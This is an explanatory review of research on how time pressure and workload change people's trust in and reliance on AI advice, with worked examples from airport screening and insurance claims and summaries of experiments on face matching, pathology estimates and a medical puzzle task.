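# Trust in AI assistants under time pressure and cognitive load, and how to evaluate people and AI together

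## Trust, reliance and workload: the terms and basic measures

Many people now make decisions at work with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The advice is often right and sometimes wrong, and each time the person has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers study when people accept or reject this advice, and how a deadline or a heavy workload affects those decisions. Their work on trust in AI assistants draws on psychology, computer science and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines.

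A reviewer at an airport screening desk sees an X-ray image of a bag and an AI system's verdict, either "clear" or "search". The belt keeps moving, so she has about six seconds to let the bag through or pull it off. Her trust is how well or badly she thinks of the system, and her reliance is whether she goes along with its verdict. An observer could count how often she follows the system, but would have to ask her how much she trusts it.

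### Origins of the subject

Research on trust and reliance grew out of work on aircraft, ships and industrial plants, where automatic controls took over tasks that people had done by hand. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as leaving its capabilities unused. They listed mental workload, along with trust and risk, among the things that influence whether people use automation at all. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes cases of both misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even while it crashed their Airbus A320. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

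Medical researchers took up the question as hospitals installed software that suggests diagnoses and warns about prescriptions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, pointed out that studies of such software mostly report better overall performance and often overlook the new errors it can introduce. Work on AI itself is more recent. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments, 20 of them published in 2023 and 2024. Unlike autopilots, chatbots can argue fluently. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), who, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared a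 conversation with a language model to a single line giving the model's answer. The conversation changed far more people's minds, but it also included reasons, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of having any argument at all.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour in this model. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

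This is why a questionnaire score can rise while behaviour stays the same. Suppose the airport shows its reviewers a presentation on the system's accuracy, and their average trust rises from 4 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale. If they were already following nearly every verdict because six seconds left no time to do anything else, they will keep doing so. If the verdicts mostly match what they would have decided anyway, higher trust will change few decisions. Reviewers also answer the questionnaire about the system in general, but they decide about one bag at a time.

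In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trusting beliefs and intentions correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI system's recommendation, which means they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of warmth and personalization in a conversational assistant, found that in every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection. Of the dimensions of trust it measured, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted the final decision.

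Reliance can also be high where trust is low. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI bad at mathematics but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Jones and colleagues measured a similar gap. Their participants discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. At the end, this group rated their likelihood of following the advisor in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had adopted its answer on the fifth question. The design explains part of this result, because the fifth question was one each participant felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. On the fourth question, where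 participants had started out confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, a difference that a single trust score does not capture.

Researchers need to see a person's decision to observe reliance. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs of real conversations record what users say next and largely omit their later decisions.

Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A reviewer may correctly judge that the system is right on 80% of bags overall, yet trust it equally on half-empty bags, where it rarely fails, and on bags full of cables, where it often fails. Her trust is then well calibrated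 on average but gives her little help with any particular bag.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the advice was right. In an invented example, the reviewer handles 100 bags and the AI verdict is right on 80 of them.

| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 68 | 12 (underreliance) | 80 |
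| Advice wrong | 9 (overreliance) | 11 | 20 |

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and the overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that she accepts, which is 9 of 20, or 45%. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that she rejects, which is 12 of 80, or 15%. There are only two possible verdicts, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer. She therefore decides 79 bags correctly, 68 by accepting right advice and 11 by rejecting wrong advice.

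If the belt speeds up and she accepts 76 of the 80 right verdicts and 11 of the 20 wrong ones, she relies on the system more, 87 times instead of 77. Her overreliance rate rises to 55% and her underreliance rate falls to 5%. She also gets 85 bags right, six more than before. A study that reported only how often she agreed with the system, or only her overreliance, would make her performance look worse. Whether it is worse depends on how serious the errors are, since a missed weapon is far worse than a needless search. Many studies omit at least one of these rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance.

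The table can only be used when there is a correct answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may be no correct answer for personal and moral advice. In those cases, researchers can measure reliance but not overreliance.

The table also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. If someone starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after the AI system gives the same one, they count as overreliant, although the advice may have changed nothing. Most researchers therefore collect a first answer before they show the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis did. Few real jobs include that step, and it is especially unlikely when people have six seconds to check each bag.

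### Automation bias

Automation bias is the use of automated advice in place of one's own search and checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias takes two forms: commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. At the screening desk, the reviewer makes a commission error when she pulls aside a harmless bag because the verdict reads "search", and an omission error when she misses a knife because no alert appeared.

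In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong prompt, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The result for missed events is firmer because it has a comparison group, whereas students without the aid received no wrong prompts to follow. Students with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84.

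The students estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their questionnaire answers showed too little trust in the aid, but they still accepted about two thirds of its wrong prompts.

Omission errors are easy to leave out of the two-by-two table because the screen shows no advice to accept or reject. An evaluator has to treat the absence of advice as a "clear" verdict and score it like any other verdict.

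### Negative consultation and weight of advice

A negative consultation is a case in which wrong advice overturns a person's right first answer. This measure is narrower than overreliance and comes closer to measuring harm caused by the advice itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted such cases among 28 pathology professionals who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI prediction. An estimate was scored as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI system, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced an error in 38.

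Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assisted estimates. The rate must be higher among estimates where a negative consultation was possible, because the 7% is calculated over all estimates, including those for which the prediction was right. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency between two sittings two weeks apart.

For numerical estimates there is a graded measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

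weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5, because she moved half the distance to the prediction. A weight of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she fully adopted the prediction. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice.

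If her first estimate and the prediction are both 30%, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero, so the measure excludes cases where person and system agree from the start. If the prediction is 50%, the weight is 1.25 when she ends at 55% and −0.25 when she moves away from the advice to 25%. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. The weight can also be very large when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a first estimate of 30%, advice of 31% and a final estimate of 34% give a weight of 4.

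Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. The pathologist who backed away to 25% would score 5 / (5 + 25), or about 0.17, as if they had taken a little of the advice. Neither version includes the correct answer, so a high weight indicates reliance, but identifying overreliance also requires checking whether the advice was correct.

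### Time pressure, cognitive load and workload

Time pressure is having less time than one would choose, or feeling pushed to finish sooner. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory and attention. Workload is the amount of work a person must handle in a period, and it is one source of both. At the screening desk, 600 bags an hour is the workload, and the resulting limit of six seconds per bag is time pressure. A tangle of cables on the screen while a colleague talks over the radio adds cognitive load, which would remain even if the belt stopped.

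Researchers produce time pressure and cognitive load in different ways, and the differences matter when results conflict. The simplest method is a deadline. Rosbach and colleagues showed a 10-second countdown for half of the images and restricted the interface once it ran out. A short viewing time limits the evidence a person can gather but not their time to think, because the image disappears after a moment and they can answer at leisure. A second task raises cognitive load without a time limit. Skitka's student participants had to keep a joystick aligned with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied load through interruptions and the complexity of the prescribing task.

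A queue, where one time limit covers a whole set of cases, most closely resembles the time pressure in most workplaces. Rosbach and colleagues note, in discussing their own study, that pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases and seldom from a fixed countdown. A pathologist with a queue can hurry through ten easy slides to gain time for a hard one. A countdown on every slide prevents this, which is one of the main ways experienced people cope.

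Whichever method they choose, researchers have to check that it worked. Response times are the most direct check for a deadline. If people finish in eight seconds without a deadline, a ten-second limit puts pressure on almost nobody. The usual check for load is a rating scale. The best known is NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. Because temporal and mental demand are separate items, the scale can help show whether a manipulation made people feel rushed or made the task feel harder. Only 5 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis measured mental demand.

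Ratings can also correct the assumption that an AI system makes work feel easier. Skitka asked her students how difficult the session was and how hard they had tried, and those with the monitoring aid gave the same answers as those without it. The aid raised their overall score but did not improve their joystick tracking.

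## Theories of how workload changes reliance on advice

A person with too much to do can save time on AI advice by accepting it without checking it or by not reading it. Theories of reliance differ on which a busy person will do. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

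Suppose a claims handler at a car insurer uses an AI system that reads each claim and shows her a verdict, "pay" or "investigate", and an estimate of the repair cost. On a quiet day she checks the photographs and the policy before she decides. On the Monday after a storm she has three times as many claims and cannot check them for every claim.

### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand a system or supervise it directly. The handler never knows how the system reaches its verdicts, and on the busy Monday she cannot check most of them either, so her general trust in the system has more influence on whether she relies on it.

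Lee and See describe three processes that shape this attitude. In the analytic process, people work through the evidence about how well the system performs. In the analogical process, they rely on categories, rules or reputation, such as a colleague's remark that the system is usually sound. The affective process is emotional, and Lee and See argue that emotions can guide behaviour when people lack the mental resources to make a calculated choice. If they are right, reliance should depend more on trust when load is high. On the busy Monday, handlers who like the system would accept more of its verdicts and handlers who dislike it would accept fewer, so the average acceptance rate might not change.

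Busy periods may also make mistaken trust harder to correct. People who trust a system tend to monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators of a simulated pasteurization plant monitored the automatic controllers more often when they distrusted them. People who distrust a system, on the other hand, may never use it enough to see it work.

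Lee and Moray, in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the controller against their confidence in their own ability. In Lee's experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three controllers. Those figures include the contribution of individual bias, so trust and self-confidence alone may explain less.

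On this account, workload changes reliance by changing the handler's confidence in her own judgement. If she feels her judgement getting worse on the busy Monday, she will follow the system more. If her twenty years in the job keep her confident, she will rely on the system about as much as before, even if her accuracy has dropped. People can badly misjudge how their own ability compares with the system's. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. They also describe drivers who trusted neither an automated hazard sign nor themselves, a conflict that increased the drivers' workload.

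### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain reliance through attention. They found that complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, when the phone is ringing and a customer is waiting, the handler may not check the AI's verdict because it seems to need nothing from her.

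This account predicts that busy users will miss more of the system's errors, especially when the system has a long record of being right, and that a second task will do more harm than a deadline on a single task. The idea grew out of experiments that Lee and See summarize. People detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only job, but they detected fewer when they also had other tasks, even if they were experienced pilots.

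A trusting personality does not seem to be what makes people miss automation failures. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring their tendency towards complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

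### Anchoring on the first figure

In anchoring, the first piece of information a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, which takes effort. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI recommendation works as an anchor, and that people short of time stop adjusting too early.

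Suppose the system estimates a repair at £500. The handler would have estimated £300 on her own, and with enough time to consider both figures she would settle on £380. If she starts from £500 and works down, she may have reached only £440 when her time runs out. Her weight of advice, measured from her own £300, is then 0.7 rather than 0.4.

If she wrote down £300 before seeing the system's figure, her own number is probably the anchor. She adjusts upwards from it and has reached £340 when she has to stop, which gives the advice a weight of 0.2. Anchoring therefore predicts that a deadline raises reliance when the advice comes first and lowers it when the person's own estimate comes first.

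Giving more weight to advice can improve people's estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice, and people usually move less than that. If a deadline raised the handler's weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.5, her estimates might improve.

The theory fits verdicts less well than figures, because there is no halfway point between "pay" and "investigate". A rushed handler might start by assuming the verdict is right and soon stop looking for reasons against it. But that is hard to distinguish from skipping a check, which other theories also predict.

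### Advice as extra work

Advice also takes effort to use. The handler has to read it and compare it with the claim, and if the assistant is a chatbot, she has to write a question first. Lee and See point out that people may leave a trusted aid unused because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which the stress of time pressure narrowed people's perception, so they used less of the available information. AI advice is part of that information, so an overloaded handler might ignore it and decide from the claim form alone.

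Workload may raise or lower reliance on an assistant's advice, depending on whether accepting or ignoring the advice takes less effort. If the assistant's verdict is pre-filled on the form, accepting it takes no effort and rejecting it takes several clicks. If the assistant is in a separate window, ignoring it is easier than consulting it. A long explanation could have either effect, since a rushed reader may skip the advice entirely or read the verdict and skip the reasons.

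When advice arrives also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation if they have already worked through the decision. Differences like these could help explain why experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time constraints, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended less.

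### When a check is worth its time

A theory can predict how busy people will behave without showing whether they should behave that way. People who monitor a reliable system only occasionally may be trusting it too much. Lee and See also mention Moray's more charitable explanation, that occasional monitoring can be optimal because it balances the effort of checking against the probability of a failure.

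A simple rule expresses that balance. Let p be the accuracy that the handler believes the advice to have, and d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one. L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the time that a check takes, in the same units as L. If she accepts the advice without checking, her expected loss is

(1 − p) × L

If she checks, she pays c every time, and an error gets past her with probability 1 − d. Her expected loss is then

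(1 − p) × (1 − d) × L + c

Checking gives the smaller loss when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose that p = 0.9 and d = 0.6, and that correcting a wrong verdict the following week takes ten minutes, so L = 10. A check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 minutes per claim. Opening the photographs takes 24 seconds, so on a quiet day c = 0.4, which is less than 0.6, and she should check. On the busy Monday, a colleague is waiting for each claim she finishes, so the same 24 seconds delay two people. Now c = 0.8, which is more than 0.6, and she should accept the verdict unchecked.

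With these values of d and L, checking is worthwhile on a quiet day if she believes the system is right less than about 93% of the time. On the busy Monday, the threshold drops to about 87%. She believes the system is right 90% of the time, so she is right to check on the quiet day but not on the Monday, even though the system's accuracy and her trust in it haven't changed.

The rule is based on the assumption that a check can only help, but the handler will sometimes overturn a right verdict. If she does this on 3% of the right verdicts she checks, and also loses ten minutes for each mistake, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.27 minutes per claim. The benefit of checking falls from 0.6 to 0.33 minutes, which is below the 0.4 needed to make checking worthwhile even on a quiet day. A small rate of false alarms matters this much because right verdicts are nine times as common as wrong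 ones.

Using one value of p for every claim is another simplification. Suppose the system is right on 97% of simple claims, which make up 80% of all claims, and on 62% of complicated ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. Checking a simple claim saves only 0.18 minutes, which is never worth the time, but checking a complicated one saves 2.28 minutes, which is worth it even on the busy Monday. A handler who can tell the two kinds apart therefore does better than one who checks everything or nothing.

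The rule also leaves out what the handler learns from checks about the system's accuracy. If she stops checking because the system is right 90% of the time, she may not notice when its accuracy falls to 70%. An occasional check that loses time on the current claim can save more time than it lost later on. The rule also treats a check as a single action that takes a fixed amount of time, although she could look at one photograph or at ten.

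### More reliance and wrong reliance

Time pressure can justify relying more on an AI system. Suppose the handler judges each claim herself before she looks at the system's verdict. She is right on 92% of claims on a quiet day and 80% on the busy Monday, while the system is right on 88% on both days. If her errors and the system's are independent, she is right in about 61% of their disagreements on the quiet day, so she should keep her own answer. On the busy Monday, the system is right in about 65% of them, so she should follow it.

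Her overreliance rate then rises from 8% to 100%, because she now accepts every wrong verdict, whereas when she keeps her own answers she agrees with one only if she has made the same mistake. But following the system also raises her accuracy on the busy Monday from 80% to 88% of claims, so it is her best option.

People rely more on advice when they accept it more often. They rely on it wrongly when they accept it but would have done better to check it or use their own answer, or when they spend time checking it but would have done better to accept it. Swaroop and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that designers should encourage people under time pressure to rely on an AI system where it is likely to be right, and slow them down on difficult tasks where it may be wrong. Lee and See cite a stronger proposal, from Moray and colleagues, that automation should have final authority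 over some decisions when time is critical.

The argument assumes that the system's accuracy stays the same, but whatever causes the pressure may also change the accuracy. Lee and See note that weather and poor maintenance can degrade automation. A storm brings more claims, and some may involve flooded engines or fallen trees, which the system has rarely processed. If the system is 75% accurate on these claims, the handler's own judgment, at 80%, is the better guide, even in a hurry.

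Wrong reliance can come from a mistaken belief about p. If the handler still believes that the system is right on 90% of claims when its accuracy after the storm is 80%, she will skip checks on the busy Monday. She then loses 0.4 minutes on every claim (the 1.2 minutes a check would save, less 0.8 for the check itself). Her belief can also be too low. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust, and that people who expect perfect automation at first may stop using it once they see it fail. If she thinks the system is right 80% of the time and the true figure is 95%, she will check every claim on a quiet day, although she loses 0.1 minutes each time (0.4 for the check, less the 0.3 it saves).

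People can also misjudge d, the share of errors a check catches, and pressure makes this more likely. The handler may believe that a glance at the photographs catches 60% of errors, when a hurried glance catches 20%. At that rate, the glance takes 0.4 minutes and saves only 0.2. She feels careful, and her employer can record that she reviewed the claim, but she would do better to check a few claims properly and leave the rest unchecked.

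She may also misjudge c. If a countdown on the screen makes her feel rushed when nobody is waiting, she may act as if c were 0.8 minutes when it is 0.4, and skip checks that are worth making. If a handler's employer pays her by the number of claims she closes and sends the errors to another department, checking costs her more than it costs the insurer, and errors cost her less. She may then check too little from the insurer's point of view even if her beliefs are all accurate, so training her to understand the system better would not help.

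### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Most of these theories can explain why people accept advice more often when they are busy, so researchers have to observe more than final answers to tell the theories apart. They can measure trust and self-confidence before and during the busy period, record what people open or look at, and vary whether the advice comes before or after people make their own estimate.

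| Account | Would support it under load | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as a guide | Earlier trust scores predict reliance better than they do on a quiet day | Reliance rises equally among people who trust the system and people who don't |
| Trust against self-confidence | Reliance rises mainly in people who lose confidence in themselves | Reliance rises while trust and self-confidence stay the same |
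| Competing tasks | People look at the source material less, and a second task has more effect than a deadline | People look as often and as carefully as before but miss more errors |
| Anchoring | A deadline raises the weight of advice when advice comes first and lowers it when it comes second | The order makes no difference |
| Advice as extra work | People open or read the advice less, especially when it is long | People read all of it and rely on it more |
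| The checking rule | People check less overall, but still check more when errors are costly | Raising the cost of an error has no effect on checking |

Response times can help separate explanations that predict the same answers. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used an evidence accumulation model, which assumes that people gather evidence for each possible answer until one reaches a threshold. Participants looked for conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task, with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. They mostly treated the less reliable aid's output as an advisor's opinion while judging the aircraft for themselves, but they counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. Those who relied more on the advice as direct evidence also tended to trust the aid more.

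Participants who answered correctly despite wrong advice took longer than they did on matched cases without an aid. If overruling an aid takes extra time, a deadline could raise overreliance by cutting off these slow, correct answers, even if trust didn't change. Loft varied the reliability of the aid, but the same kind of model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, could be applied to workload. A person who lowers the threshold to meet a deadline would answer faster and make more mistakes. A person distracted by a second task would gather evidence from the display more slowly and make more mistakes without answering faster.

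## Experiments with time limits

A deadline usually makes people less accurate when they work alone, so correct advice should help them more. But the deadline also leaves them less time to notice when advice is wrong. Researchers have tested both effects with time limits from two seconds for a pair of photographs to half an hour for an essay.

### Gains from right advice

Border officers and shop assistants often have to judge whether a photograph shows the person in front of them. People get about 20% to 30% of these judgments wrong when they don't know the faces. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States to compare 78 pairs of faces online. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten, but participants could take as long as they liked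 to answer. They first decided alone whether the two photographs showed the same person. They then saw a facial recognition system's decision and gave a final answer, without seeing the photographs again.

The researchers started from the verdicts of a real algorithm, which had classified every pair correctly, and reversed six of them, two at each viewing time. The system shown to participants was therefore right on 72 of 78 pairs (92.3%), and the instructions stated this figure.

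| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain (percentage points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

The first-answer figures are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. Over all the pairs, accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. The gain was significantly larger at two seconds than at ten, and the gain at five seconds did not differ significantly from either. People were less accurate with two seconds than with ten, by 4.8 percentage points without advice and 2.2 with it.

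Participants also changed more of their answers at two seconds, but Hua and colleagues point out that they had more chances to do so. Their first answers were wrong more often at two seconds, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right. The result therefore does not establish that people who disagree with the system are much more likely to give way when rushed.

Even at two seconds, people relied on the system too little. Across the whole session, they got about 61.5 of the 78 pairs right on average, while the system got 72 right, so they must have rejected at least ten of its correct verdicts on average.

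The larger gain under pressure also comes from the second of two experiments. In the first, which used a different set of faces, the same researchers found a similar pattern but no significant effect, despite a large sample. They think the task was too easy for the advice to help much, because participants were already so accurate on their own. They then switched to harder faces and registered their hypotheses again before collecting data. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the extra benefit appears only when people have plenty of room to improve.

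Swaroop and colleagues found a larger benefit with a slower task. Their participants played doctors who chose a medicine for each sick alien by applying a list of logical rules to its symptoms. All the information stayed on the screen. The AI system recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A correct but inferior medicine earned half a point, so the system's accuracy was 0.70.

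In the second of their two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working. The other half saw no timer. Some participants had no AI advice, some saw it with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change.

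| Advice | Accuracy, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | n/a | 0.51 | 44 | n/a |
| Before a first answer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timer made people without advice much less accurate, but people with advice lost only about 0.03 in accuracy. So the advantage of people who saw advice first over those who had none grew from 0.11 to 0.23. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparisons are between different people and the groups without advice were about half the size of the others.

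Under the timer, people who saw the advice first were also faster, taking 41 seconds per puzzle compared with 55 for people who saw it second. In 20 minutes, a person could finish about 29 puzzles and earn roughly 22 points at the faster speed, compared with about 22 puzzles and roughly 17 points at the slower one. A clinic with a full waiting room might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy per patient to treat a third more patients, if the extra errors were minor.

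An aid may protect accuracy under time pressure because people rely on it more and search less themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in simulated medical images, and used mouse movements to track how much of each image they searched. Time pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. The researchers concluded that people were following the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly. This causes few errors when the aid is highly reliable, but it would let most of a poor aid's errors through.

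### Acceptance of wrong advice

Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. After participants saw the system's verdict, their accuracy on the pairs of faces it got wrong fell, relative to its starting level, by 44.4% at two seconds of viewing, 45.3% at five seconds and 31.1% at ten seconds. This roughly matches the prediction, but the difference between the viewing times was not significant (p = 0.29).

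That test had little chance of detecting a difference. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so a participant's score on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Hua and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted the system to be about as accurate as modern ones, and they say that an experiment with more errors is needed. Their data are compatible with either no increase or a substantial increase in overreliance under time pressure.

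Whether participants switched depended more on their confidence in their first answer than on whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer to match the system on 16% of the pairs it got right and 18% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had described their first answer as a guess, these figures were 30% and 33%. When they had been "definitely" sure, both were 6.7%. These percentages include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with the system. The comparison is also a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers placed the system's errors on pairs that were close calls for the original algorithm.

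The pathology professionals tested by Rosbach and colleagues saw far more wrong advice. The AI system's cell detections were highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and contained substantial errors on the rest. Negative consultations were equally common with and without a 10-second countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition.

However, the mistakes were larger under the countdown. In the negative consultations, the final estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. They did not test the difference for significance, and there were only 19 cases in each condition. The errors also varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 17.4 points, so a few unusual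 estimates could have produced the gap.

The pathologists relied more on the predictions under the countdown. Their average normalised weight of advice rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. A statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the pathologist's unaided estimate and the AI prediction gave a similar result. The AI prediction's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the unaided estimate's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

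Reliance can rise in this way without producing more negative consultations, because an estimate counted as wrong only if it fell on the wrong side of 25%. For example, a pathologist might correctly estimate that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, then see an AI prediction of 15%. If she gives the prediction a weight of 0.48, her final estimate is 28%, and if she gives it a weight of 0.54, her final estimate is 26.5%. The second estimate is worse, but both are above 25%, so neither counts as a negative consultation.

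Some of the measured rise in reliance may come from the countdown making the pathologists' estimates less steady. The measure counts any difference between the two sittings as a response to the prediction, so less steady estimates would increase it even among people who ignored the AI system. The pathologists made half of their unaided estimates under the countdown, and these missed the truth by 15.3 points on average, compared with 13.6 points for those made without it.

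Rosbach and colleagues also compared good and bad advice. Predictions closer to the truth than the pathologist's unaided estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the final estimate, while those further away had a weight of 0.30. The pathologists therefore seem to have had some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. But part of the difference would appear even without that ability, because someone who made an unusually poor estimate at the first sitting would probably make a better one two weeks later, and so end up closer to an accurate prediction. The researchers did not split these figures by time condition, so the higher reliance under the countdown could reflect more use of good advice, more use of bad advice, or both.

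The clearest increase in overreliance comes from Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. Among people who saw the advice before answering, the timer raised the overreliance rate from 41% to 59%, a significant increase. Among people who answered first, it rose from 36% to 44%, which the researchers describe as marginal. They counted any recommendation other than the best medicine as wrong, so these rates include cases in which someone accepted a correct but inferior medicine.

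Accuracy barely fell because only 40% of the recommendations were flawed. People accepted these 18 percentage points more often, which affected about 7% of puzzles, and half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. Someone who rejected a flawed recommendation might also have chosen something worse. In a hospital, following flawed advice in an extra 7% of cases could matter far more, even if average accuracy hardly changed.

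### Habits that outlast the timer

Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment used the same puzzles with 159 people, but every participant worked both with and without the timer. The session had four five-minute blocks, and the timer appeared in every other block. Among people who saw advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant.

The timed blocks seem to have changed how people worked in the untimed ones. Participants who began without a timer were much slower in that first block than in their next untimed block, which came after they had worked with the timer. In that later block, they worked almost as they did under time pressure. Overreliance in the first block predicted overreliance in the rest of the session only when the first block was timed.

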